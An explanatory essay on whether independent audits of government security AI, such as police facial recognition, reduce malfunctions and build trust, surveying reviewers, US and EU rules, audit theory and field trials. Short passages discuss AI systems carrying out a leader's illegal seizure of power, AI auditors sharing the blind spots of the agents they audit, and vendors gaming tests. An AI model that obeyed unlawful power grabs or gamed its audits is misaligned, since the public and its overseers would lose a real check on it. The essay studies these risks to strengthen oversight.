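# Independent auditing and outside scrutiny of government AI: whether it reduces malfunction and builds public trust

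## What outside scrutiny of government AI means and who carries it out

Outside scrutiny of government AI means that people who do not answer to a public body examine its AI systems. Police forces use AI to recognise faces and plan patrols, border agencies to assess travellers, intelligence services to sort through the information they collect, and armed forces to select targets. The term "security AI" covers all these uses. Supporters of outside scrutiny hope it will make the systems malfunction less often and give the public good reason to trust the agencies that run them.

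Facial recognition is the most familiar case. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police installing mobile cameras in a shopping mall to find wanted people. Officers first load a watchlist of faces to search for. As shoppers pass a camera, the software turns each face into a string of numbers, scores its similarity to every face on the watchlist, and alerts an officer when a score is high enough. This is live facial recognition, whereas in retrospective facial recognition an investigator later searches a database using a stored image, such as a still from a shop's security camera.

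Such a system can malfunction in four ways. It can report a wrong match, so that officers stop and perhaps arrest a shopper who merely resembles someone on the watchlist. It can miss a wanted person, which draws no complaints and usually goes unnoticed unless a tester has put volunteers on the watchlist and sent them past the camera. Its errors can fall more heavily on some groups, such as women or Black people. Accuracy tests will not detect the fourth kind of malfunction, in which the software works as its makers intended but police use it beyond their authorisation, for instance by adding peaceful protesters to a list meant for violent offenders.

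Engineers measure missed and wrong matches with two rates. The true-positive identification rate is the share of people on the watchlist whom the system correctly identifies; the rest are missed matches. The false-positive identification rate is the share of people not on the watchlist for whom the system still reports a match. Both rates depend on the threshold, the similarity score above which the system reports a match. If police raise the threshold, fewer innocent shoppers trigger an alert, but the system misses more wanted people. Lowering it does the opposite, so a claim about accuracy means little unless it states the threshold used.

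The share of alerts that are wrong also depends on the size of the crowd. In an invented example, 50,000 people pass the cameras in a day and ten of them are on the watchlist. With a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the system finds nine of the ten and raises about 50 false alerts. It wrongly flags only one in a thousand people who are not on the watchlist, yet more than four in five of its alerts are wrong. A police force could accurately quote one of these figures and a campaign group the other. To find unequal errors, a reviewer has to calculate the true-positive and false-positive rates separately for each group, at the threshold that police actually use, because a low overall error rate can hide a high rate for a group that makes up a small part of the crowd.

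### Audit, external scrutiny and independence

An audit is a structured examination of a system or agency against stated criteria that ends in a finding. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) includes independence in the definition, as many people do. It seems better to treat auditing and independence separately, since someone can carry out a structured, thorough examination while working for the party being examined. External scrutiny is a broader term that covers any examination by people who do not answer to the agency, including a lawsuit or a newspaper investigation that follows no checklist.

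A reviewer is independent when the reviewed body does not control their appointment, their pay, what they can see, or whether their findings are published. Independence comes in degrees, and a reviewer can have a lot of it in one respect and little in another. For example, a university researcher may be free to publish anything but have almost no access to the system under review.

The strengths and weaknesses of a review depend on the reviewer's relationship to the agency. When an agency reviews its own system, its staff know the software, have full access to it, and can fix faults before launch. But outsiders tend not to believe the results, which Verma and colleagues attribute partly to organisations carrying out internal audits in very different ways and partly to their rarely sharing the findings. An agency can instead hire a contractor, which may have skills its own staff lack. But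 the agency writes the terms, often owns the report, and decides who gets the next contract, so the contractor has a reason to soften its criticism. A body the agency does not control can choose its own questions and publish findings that embarrass the agency, but it tends to know less about the system and to become involved later. Verma and colleagues point out that when external audits come after deployment, harm can spread before faults are fixed.

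Any review depends on records. Auditability is the capacity of a system, and of the organisation around it, to support an independent evaluation. It differs from transparency. Police, for example, can keep a watchlist secret from the public and still let a cleared auditor read it, along with the logs of every alert. *Statement 4* of the Australian Government's technical standard for AI requires agencies to provide "end-to-end auditability". It lists measures that this "may include", such as a log of who modified a system, under what authority and why. The auditor's independence appears only in that list, so an agency could apparently meet the requirement by keeping excellent records and having its own staff review them.

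### Who reviews, and with what powers

Audit offices are state bodies that examine government for the legislature. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has a legal right to the records of federal agencies and can sue an agency that withholds them, though not over activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. It can recommend changes but not order them, and the agency must tell Congress in writing what it did about the recommendations. In *The NAO's AI Strategy*, Britain's National Audit Office promises "independent assurance" over how the bodies it audits use AI. It too has a legal right of access and can only make recommendations. It audits the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, but local auditors examine the accounts of individual police forces, which run the cameras.

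An inspector general works inside a department but has legal protection to investigate it. US inspectors general can see their department's records and subpoena documents from its contractors, which matters when a private company owns the software. Their findings do not bind the department. The heads of several security departments, including Defense, Justice and Homeland Security, may halt an inquiry that touches certain sensitive matters, but Congress must be told. The president can also remove an inspector general. Inspectors general therefore have closer access than almost any other reviewer, but the way they are appointed makes them less independent than an audit office.

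Data protection regulators in the EU can demand access to the personal data that a police force processes and to the information they need about how it does so, and they can order the force to correct the processing or stop. The UK's Information Commissioner can demand information, carry out a compulsory assessment, issue an enforcement notice and impose a fine. Because these regulators' remit is personal data, it covers a face-matching system well but hardly applies to a system that guides a drone. The United States has no general federal data protection regulator.

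Courts can go further still, because a judge can order a police force to disclose documents, declare its use of a system unlawful and forbid it to continue. But a court acts only when somebody brings a case, and someone arrested after a wrong match may never learn that software was involved. Legislatures can act without waiting for a case. Their committees can summon officials and, in the US Congress, compel testimony and documents by subpoena. The full legislature can change the law, cut a budget or ban a tool. In 2019, San Francisco's board of supervisors banned city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. Few legislators have the time or training to examine an error rate, so they rely on other reviewers' findings.

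Measurement laboratories are trained to test AI systems but have almost no power over the agencies that use them or the companies that make them. The best known is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs facial recognition software on large collections of images and publishes the error rates. Developers submit their products voluntarily. The institute cannot demand a police force's watchlist, camera footage or match threshold, and it cannot take a poor product off the market. Britain's National Physical Laboratory has tested police systems in the street, but it relied on the forces' cooperation.

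Academics and journalists have no special right of access to government AI systems. They file freedom of information requests, which police can often refuse on law enforcement grounds, use leaks and court records, or feed a system inputs and examine its outputs. These methods can be enough for an audit. Verma and colleagues cite the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 audit of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Without access to the program's code, the reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among people who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black defendants as higher-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The company behind COMPAS disputed the analysis, arguing that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending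 whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica had no power to make a court change its practice.

### What US federal agencies must do

These reviewers mostly decide for themselves when to conduct a review. A separate question is whether any rule requires an agency to test a system, or submit it to review, before anything goes wrong.

The main federal rule in the United States is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum that Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, sent to agency heads on 3 April 2025. It requires agencies to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Many police tools are presumed to be high-impact when used this way, including those that match faces, identify suspects, forecast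 crime or monitor social media. So are risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter the country.

For each high-impact use, the agency must:

- test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world;
- complete an impact assessment that covers the quality of the data and the likely effects on privacy and civil rights;
- monitor the system once it is running;
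- train its operators and keep suitable human oversight;
- give people affected a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- let users and the public comment, again where appropriate.

Agencies had 365 days to put this in place, so the deadline passed on 3 April 2026. Agencies must stop using any system that does not comply.

Very little of this is external. The impact assessment needs an independent review, but Vought defines the reviewer as someone "within the agency who has not been involved in the development". An agency that cannot see a vendor's code may send the vendor test data and accept the results the vendor returns. The agency's own chief AI officer can waive any of the practices after finding in writing that compliance would raise overall risks or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days, and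 the agency must normally publish a summary, which gives outsiders some record of the waivers. Small pilot projects are exempt if the same officer certifies them. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person wrongly detained by a federal agent cannot sue under it.

It also covers less than the list of police tools suggests. It binds federal agencies such as the FBI and the border force, but not the state and city departments that do most American policing. It does not apply to national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices.

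Vought writes that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, but also that a tool in a listed category can avoid that label if its output does not in fact serve as a "principal basis" for the agency's action. The federal personnel office relied on this wording in August 2026, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). It advised that AI which helps to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, so long as an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the result. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that a number of agencies had reasoned the same way in their latest lists of AI uses, and that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still avoid the safeguards. The advice concerned hiring, but police commonly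 describe a facial match as a lead for a detective to follow up, and an agency could argue that a lead is not a principal basis for an arrest.

### What the EU AI Act requires of police

The EU's AI Act goes further towards outside review, though much of it has yet to take effect. It does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. According to Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification*, the Act generally prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, and classes retrospective facial recognition as high-risk, which means it is lawful but subject to duties.

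The exceptions for live use include searches for missing people, threats of terrorist attack and suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, under the text of Article 5 that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, police must first assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database, and obtain authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority. The authorisation has to be specific to each use and the decision binding, according to the European Commission's *Recital 35*. In an emergency police may start first, but must ask within 24 hours. The prohibition and its exceptions have applied since 2 February 2025. (The UK, outside the EU, has no equivalent statute, and its government plans a new oversight body.)

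The European Commission's *Article 26* sets a looser rule for retrospective searches aimed at a particular person, requiring police to get authorisation in advance or within 48 hours. They need no authorisation for the initial identification of a suspect from objective facts linked to the crime, which is probably what detectives most often want the software for. Police must also document each use, keep logs for at least six months and register the system. A judge who authorises a search considers whether it is necessary and lawful. This guards against use beyond authorisation, but the judge will not normally learn the system's false-positive rate or how it differs between groups.

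These high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an amendment came into force that moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including law enforcement tools, as the National Law Review notes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national bodies to assess compliance. Systems already in service by the new date must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force that installs a retrospective system in 2026 and leaves its design alone could therefore run it for almost four years before the Act's high-risk duties apply, although data protection law covers it throughout.

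Once the duties do apply, the European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who checks that a system meets them, depending on the type of system. A supplier of facial recognition that has fully applied the official technical standards may certify its own product. If the standards do not exist, or the supplier has applied only part of them, an outside assessor must examine the technical documentation and the supplier's quality controls. When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, that assessor is the market surveillance authority, a public regulator. For these uses, it will usually be the data protection regulator or a body with similar independence. Outside assessment is therefore compulsory while the standards remain unfinished, but once they are complete, suppliers will be able to avoid it by applying them in full.

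Other security tools get no outside assessment before they go into use. The supplier alone checks software that helps police judge the reliability of evidence or helps border officers assess an asylum claim, and a police force that builds its own tool checks its own work. The text of the Act does not support Verma and colleagues' claim that outside assessors will evaluate law enforcement systems in general. Regulators can still step in once a tool is in use. Under the 2026 amendment, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the supplier or the police if necessary. The European Commission can also extend outside assessment to these tools, after considering how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

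## Why outside scrutiny might prevent failures, and why it might not

A rule requiring outside assessment prevents malfunctions only if someone reviews the system, finds the fault and tells a person with the power to act, and that person corrects it. For instance, a laboratory may find that a face-matching program makes more wrong matches for Black women than for white men and publish the figures, but a police force that uses the program may never read them.

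The chances of success at each step multiply, so a process that works fairly well throughout can still achieve little. In an invented example, government systems contain 1,000 faults. Reviewers examine systems that contain half of them (500), find 60% of those (300) and report 80% of what they find (240). Agencies then correct half of the reported faults (120), which is 12% of the original total. If agencies corrected every reported fault, the figure would double to 24%.

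Reviewing every system would also double the figure, but would take about twice as many reviewers. If reviewers found and reported every fault in the systems they examined, but agencies still ignored half of the findings, the figure would reach only 25%. Accountants often define audit quality by finding and reporting alone, so an audit can be rated excellent even if it changes nothing. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, cites a much-used 1981 definition of audit quality as the probability that an auditor both discovers a breach in a client's accounts and reports it.

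The example counts all faults equally. Reviewers who start with the systems most likely to hurt people could remove much more than 12% of the harm, and reviewers who mostly catch trivial faults would remove less. The example also suggests why no single kind of reviewer is enough. Measurement laboratories are good at finding errors and courts can order corrections, so a lawsuit that uses a laboratory's figures combines both strengths.

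Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, describes a similar chain in which a body with authority requests information, the people responsible for the system answer, the two sides discuss the answer, the body reaches a judgment and imposes a sanction, and the developers update the system. Kun holds that without a sanction there is no accountability. The sanction can be mild, though. His example of a good audit is one of pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants. Outside researchers checked whether it tested its models properly for unequal selection rates, and agreed to give it 30 days to fix any problem before they published. Publication was the only sanction. That may be enough for a company that could lose clients, but a police force doesn't face that risk.

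### Faults that nobody has to find

Scrutiny can also prevent faults that no reviewer sees. An agency that expects a review may test its software harder before launch, or decide against a poor product. Kun quotes the political scientist Mark Bovens, who observed that many officials anticipate criticism and adjust their policies in advance. Suppose the prospect of review led agencies to avoid 100 of the 1,000 faults in the example. If reviewers then removed 12% of the remaining 900, or 108, the total would fall by 208 faults, about 21%. Even this modest deterrence would prevent nearly as many faults as the reviews themselves removed.

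But an agency has little to fear from reviewers whose findings it can ignore, or from an auditor who depends on it for work, a problem researchers have studied in randomised trials of auditor pay. The prospect of review also can't do much about a fault that the agency doesn't know how to detect. It may even make matters worse if officials respond by keeping thinner records or by arguing that a tool falls outside the rules. US federal agencies can already argue that a tool isn't covered because its output is not a "principal basis" for a decision.

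### When reviewers share the insiders' blind spots

An outsider adds most when they make different mistakes from the insiders. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) apply this idea to AI programs that audit AI agents, which are programs that act with little supervision. Suppose an agent and its auditor each miss one fault in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one fault in a hundred gets past both, but if they always miss the same faults, one in ten still gets through and the auditor adds nothing. When each misses a share *p* of the faults and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that escapes both is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). In this example, 5.5% of faults would escape both at a correlation of 0.5.

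Adding auditors of the same kind soon stops helping. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, *n* auditors with a correlation of *ρ* between them are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand are equivalent to fewer than two. The model implies that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure is based on assumptions rather than measurements of real audits, including that 90% of the AI auditor's misses share a cause with those of the system under audit, and that the internal team has a 60% chance of reporting a fault.

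The reasoning also applies to people. A reviewer who is independent of the police but tests their software on the same clear photographs the vendor used will probably miss the same faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an older experiment in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than if their failures had been unrelated. Independence in pay and appointment makes a reviewer more willing to report a fault, but finding one that insiders missed usually also requires different data or methods.

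### What a pass is worth

When reviewers find nothing wrong, the system may be sound or the review may have been too weak to expose its faults. The philosopher Deborah Mayo's *Severe Testing* (2019) gives a standard for judging which is true. A claim passes a severe test only if the test would probably have refuted it had it been false. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a check that would fail this standard, a monitor that looks for changes to web pages by comparing only their lengths. It would have missed 294 of the 298 pages whose content changed between two visits, because their lengths stayed exactly the same.

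Some invented numbers show how much the strictness of an audit matters. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 government systems are sound, and that strict and lax auditors both pass 95% of the sound ones. The strict auditors also pass 30% of the faulty systems, while the lax auditors pass 90%.

| | Strict auditor | Lax auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Sound systems that pass | 665 | 665 |
| Faulty systems that pass | 90 | 270 |
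| Chance that a system that passes is sound | 88% | 71% |
| Chance that a system that fails is faulty | 86% | 46% |

Before any audit, a member of the public could be 70% confident that a given system was sound. A pass from the strict auditor raises that to about 88%, because 665 of the 755 systems that pass are sound. A pass from the lax auditor raises it to only about 71%, which is too small a gain to be of much use. A fail from the lax auditor is not much use either, since more than half of the systems it fails are sound. The two auditors treat sound systems identically, so an agency with a sound system would notice no difference between them.

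Even a careful test can miss a fault if its sample is too small. For example, a face-matching system might wrongly flag one in 200 women from a minority group, five times its rate for everyone else. If a tester sends 200 women from that group past the camera once each, there is a 37% chance that the system flags none of them, and the tester may then report no sign of unequal errors. Readers of a clean result therefore need to know how large a fault the test could have missed.

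A passing audit result can also go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. They are writing about the companies that build the most advanced AI models, whose products change faster than most police cameras. But a police force can alter its threshold or replace its watchlist in an afternoon, and either change could invalidate a published error rate. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding is valid, and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

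They also propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust from the company. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Current practice reaches the lowest level at best. This matters for US federal agencies, which may accept a vendor's own test results when they cannot see its code. They then have to trust that the vendor reported those results honestly.

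### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks raising public trust is the wrong aim for audits, though politicians often defend them on that ground. Her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* distinguishes trust, an attitude people hold, from trustworthiness, which is whether a person or institution deserves that trust. The two often don't match. Professional investors entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, while some parents refused a measles vaccine that was much safer than the disease. Polls measure only trust. A 2007 British poll found that 90% of people generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists, but these figures don't help anyone decide whether to believe a particular doctor.

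In O'Neill's view, an audit should affect trust only because a good one can show whether an institution is trustworthy, which gives people reasons to trust it or not. An honest audit that finds a fault should therefore reduce trust in the faulty system. If a reviewer shows that a police force's cameras wrongly flag Black shoppers ten times as often as white shoppers, people who then trust the cameras less have understood the finding correctly. A government that judged the audit by whether trust rose in the next opinion poll would count it as a failure.

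Trust in the agency is a separate matter, because O'Neill wants people to judge particular claims and commitments rather than institutions as a whole. A force that promised equal accuracy made a false claim. If it also invited the review, published the result and switched the cameras off, it gave some evidence of honesty, though not of competence. The reviewer gains credibility too, because people have more reason to believe a pass from an auditor who sometimes fails systems. Experiments on public opinion can test whether people reason this way.

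O'Neill says audit should give institutions a reason to behave well and give the public evidence they can use, but the same audit may not do both. A long technical report may be useful to managers and mean nothing to anyone else. Simplifying it can mislead people. School league tables, for example, are easy to read but assume that exam grades in every subject are equivalent. With security AI, secrecy may mean that the public sees only a summary, or nothing at all. People then have to judge the reviewer by who appointed them, what they could see and whether they have ever published anything that embarrassed the agency. This is often the only evidence available, though it is weaker than a readable report.

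She also points out that public trust fell during the decades when Britain and other countries built up systems of accountability, and asks whether they chose the wrong remedy. The timing is striking, but it is weak evidence because trust may have fallen for other reasons. O'Neill accepts that in some cases the explanation is real malpractice or incompetence. Some of the earlier trust may also have been undeserved. She would rather see research on whether audits make institutions behave better than more surveys of trust, though she admits that such research is much harder to do.

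### The case for scrutiny

The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo proposes giving agencies a reason to seek audits. American judges reviewing a technical decision have usually deferred to the agency's expertise and checked only that it followed proper procedure. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), Caputo argues that when an agency relies on AI, courts should defer to audits instead. The agency would compile a dossier on each system, covering its purpose, its data, its accuracy for different groups, attempts to make it fail, and every later change. It would also monitor the system in use and obtain independent verification that it had met the auditing standards. A court would then presume that the technical side of the agency's decision was reasonable. Agencies that skipped the audit would face more sceptical judges.

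The proposal would raise the share of systems that reviewers examine without forcing any agency to submit to review. It would also spare judges from evaluating computer models, which they are bad at, because they could instead check whether the agency tested the model as the standards require.

An agency could earn the same presumption from a lax auditor as from a strict one. The value of an audit therefore depends on the standards, which are immature. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published work on auditing whole AI systems, identified more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor should be, and about two-thirds of the audits were concepts or proposals.

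Caputo's best answer is that a challenger can overturn the presumption by using evidence from the dossier to identify a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests missed. This is a good answer for a visa applicant whose lawyer can read the dossier, but a much weaker one for someone on a secret watchlist. Caputo suggests that courts could show confidential material to the challenger's experts under a protective order, but he has vendors' trade secrets in mind, and classified systems would be harder. The dossier would also apply only when agencies use AI to make rules or decide individual cases, so it fits an asylum decision better than a police stop in the street.

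Choosing who does the auditing is also difficult. Caputo considers an agency's own auditors necessary but not sufficient, and suggests adding the GAO, inspectors general and a central reviewer, perhaps in the White House budget office. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended Congress's long-standing power to protect the leaders of expert agencies from being fired by the president. A reviewer in the budget office would answer to the same president as the agencies it reviewed. The GAO works for Congress, so it looks like a safer choice for systems that a president might want to misuse.

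*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) addresses that danger and offers a different reason for scrutiny. A leader who wants to seize or keep power illegally has always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse, resign or tell a journalist. If AI systems that obey the leader can do the same work, that protection disappears. On a smaller scale, an analyst who is ordered to add peaceful protesters to a watchlist can refuse or go to the inspector general. Software that updates the watchlist automatically will do neither unless somebody has designed it to. Outside scrutiny would have to replace the check that governments got automatically by employing people.

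The human check was arguably never very good, since officials have carried out plenty of unlawful orders and few people report their own employer. AI could even make abuse easier to detect, because software can log every instruction, whereas spoken orders leave no trace. Developers can also train AI systems to refuse illegal commands, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. Outsiders are still needed to check that the systems do refuse, and a log is useful only if the people giving the orders cannot alter it or dismiss whoever reads it. An annual audit would also come too late to stop a fast seizure of power. These problems favour continuous access for reviewers, with copies of the logs held outside the agency.

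The strength of this argument for outside scrutiny depends on how many people the AI has really replaced. A facial recognition system still needs officers to make arrests. But Caputo warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it, so an official may still be in the job but no longer act as a check. He suggests looking for officials who never overrule the system, or who approve its recommendations too quickly to have read them. An outside reviewer with access to the logs could do this cheaply.

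### The case against

The best-known critic of auditing is Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics. In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) attributes the spread of audits through British and North American institutions from the early 1980s onward to political demands for accountability and control. His subtitle calls audits "rituals of verification". He argues that auditors can rarely inspect the work itself, so they inspect the organisation's systems for controlling it, and the organisation responds by producing the records that auditors want to see. The audit reassures people, but they learn little about the quality of the work. When a scandal follows, politicians call for more auditing.

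An auditor of police AI could confirm that a force had written an impact assessment, trained its officers and kept its logs for six months, without anyone measuring how often the cameras were wrong. Such an audit might be sincere, or it might be audit washing, in which a weak audit makes a poor system look sound. Brundage and colleagues, who favour auditing, also fear that it could decline into a "checkbox exercise".

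In a 2000 essay, *The audit society*, Power wrote that many of his claims needed more empirical support, and that researchers still had to show that the audit explosion was more than a British phenomenon. In an article for The Independent about an earlier pamphlet, he wrote that government and business need demanding audits because they tend towards fraud and waste without strict external oversight. He objected that a narrow kind of formal audit had pushed out more local and face-to-face kinds of accountability.

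The best reply to Power is that some reviewers can examine the work itself. A tester who sends volunteers past a camera and counts the errors does not have to rely on the force's paperwork, so Power's argument is much stronger against audits of procedure than against tests of performance. But O'Neill notes that measuring schools by exam results distorted the teaching they were supposed to measure, and a vendor could similarly tune its software to a familiar set of test images. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors choose their own measures and protect them against gaming.

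A more practical objection is that audits cause delay. Caputo wants more auditing of AI, but he complains that layers of procedure have made American government slow and hard to understand. Revising one air-quality limit took three years and required officials to process 700,000 comments. Review before launch also slows agencies down. In the example of 1,000 systems, the strict auditor blocks 210 faulty ones, but also blocks 35 sound ones and makes another 665 wait. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the systems do. Delaying a tool that finds missing children could lead to deaths, while delaying one that plans patrols probably does little harm. Agencies can reduce the delay by starting with a small supervised trial.

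Skipping the review does not always save time, either. Kun describes how the Houston school district used a secret commercial algorithm to evaluate its teachers, with consequences including dismissal. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how it calculated the scores. The teachers won in court about a decade after the district introduced the algorithm.

A government can't afford to examine every system closely. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and called 445 of them high-impact. Concentrating on those, about one in eight, seems manageable, and Caputo adds that one audit of a system can serve for many later decisions. But the agencies themselves decide which uses count as high-impact, so an outside reviewer would also need to sample the other 3,166.

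The last worry is that adding a reviewer gives everyone somebody else to blame. After a wrongful arrest, the police can say that the auditor passed the system, the auditor can say that nobody asked about poor lighting, and the vendor can say that the police set the threshold too low. Caputo's dossier would name the people who own the system, authorise changes and review its performance. That should make excuses harder, especially if the auditor has to state in advance what the audit left out, but naming people helps only if somebody can discipline them or take the system out of use. And if courts defer to audits, a police chief with a valid certificate has less reason to keep asking whether the system works.

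## Randomised trials of auditing and inspection in other fields

The most direct way to learn whether audits make government AI fail less often would be to randomly assign half of several hundred systems to an outside audit and count the malfunctions in both halves a year later. Random assignment matters because inspectors normally go where they expect trouble. One US federal safety programme, for example, sent inspectors to workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. Some of those workplaces had probably just had an unlucky year, and their injuries would have fallen even without an inspection. AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that comparing inspected with uninspected workplaces can give highly inaccurate results, even when researchers adjust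 for the differences they can see.

In four studies, economists used lotteries to study audits and inspections of factories, village roads, town halls and workplaces. None involved software, but they test two steps that any audit of AI depends on: whether the auditor reports honestly and whether the audited body then behaves better.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had the same power over their pollution auditors that an agency has over a contractor it hires. Since 1996, a court order had required the more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable, even though an auditor could lose its licence for filing a false report and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid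 about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the area, cost roughly $800. Many auditors presumably skipped some of the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants carried on as before. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

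- They assigned each plant an auditor by lottery, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of about $900 that covered the work and left a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per plant and the least accurate quarter $700.

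Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system and kept the results from the regulator. This let the researchers compare the old-system auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions. For airborne particles, the auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% were. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the old-system readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

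The new arrangements cut these false passes by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement. Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39% of the particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings at the same plants.

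About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution directly. Plants under the new rules emitted 0.21 standard deviations less (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from cleaner waste water. Part of the effect depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are real because those plants had long records of violations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose only slightly, from 57% to about 60%, a difference that could be due to chance.

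Honest reports led mainly the dirtiest plants to cut pollution, probably because those plants had the most reason to expect a penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Auditors who were paid more but not checked could keep the extra money, and auditors assigned by lottery but paid too little could not afford to take samples. The researchers tentatively put the extra cost at $1,300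 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They also warn that over a longer period the colleges might start colluding with the auditors.

### Roads, town halls and workplaces

The Gujarat experiment changed auditors' incentives in a system where every plant was already supposed to have an audit. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested the effect of making an audit certain, in 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java that were each about to surface a road with public money. A village normally had a 4% chance of a visit from the government's audit agency. In 283 villages, chosen by lottery in clusters of neighbours, officials learned before construction began that the agency would audit them and read out its findings at a public meeting.

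To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig holes in the finished roads and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. Surveyors checked local prices and asked workers what they had earned. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent. In villages with no promise of an audit, about 28% of the money was missing. Promising an audit cut the missing share by about eight percentage points. Depending on the statistical method, the estimates for the main road ranged from five to nine points, and the lowest could be due to chance.

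Most of the effect seems to have come from the threat of an audit. The engineers measured the roads before the final audits took place, and villages that had also been audited during construction did no better than those still waiting for an audit. This is good evidence that officials who expect scrutiny change their behaviour in advance. The threat also had a larger effect when officials had more to lose. Where the village head faced an election within two years, the missing share fell to about 6%.

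Even so, almost 20% of the money went missing in audited villages as a whole. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural faults, such as badly kept ledgers and missing receipts, which could not support a prosecution. The auditors' focus on paperwork fits Michael Power's theory, but his critics could point out that the paperwork was informative, since villages with better-kept records also had less money missing.

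Officials also seem to have shifted some of their corruption to hiring for the road project, which the auditors did not check. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on it, a large increase given that only 30% of households had such work. Olken suspects nepotism, though an official who feared an audit might also have hired relatives because they were reliable.

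Olken also tested scrutiny by villagers, handing out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the total amount missing barely changed. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) re-examined the experiment and found that greater participation by villagers reduced missing money, but only in villages without an audit. If people become less watchful once they know that an official is checking, a government audit of police cameras could weaken the scrutiny that campaigners and journalists already provide.

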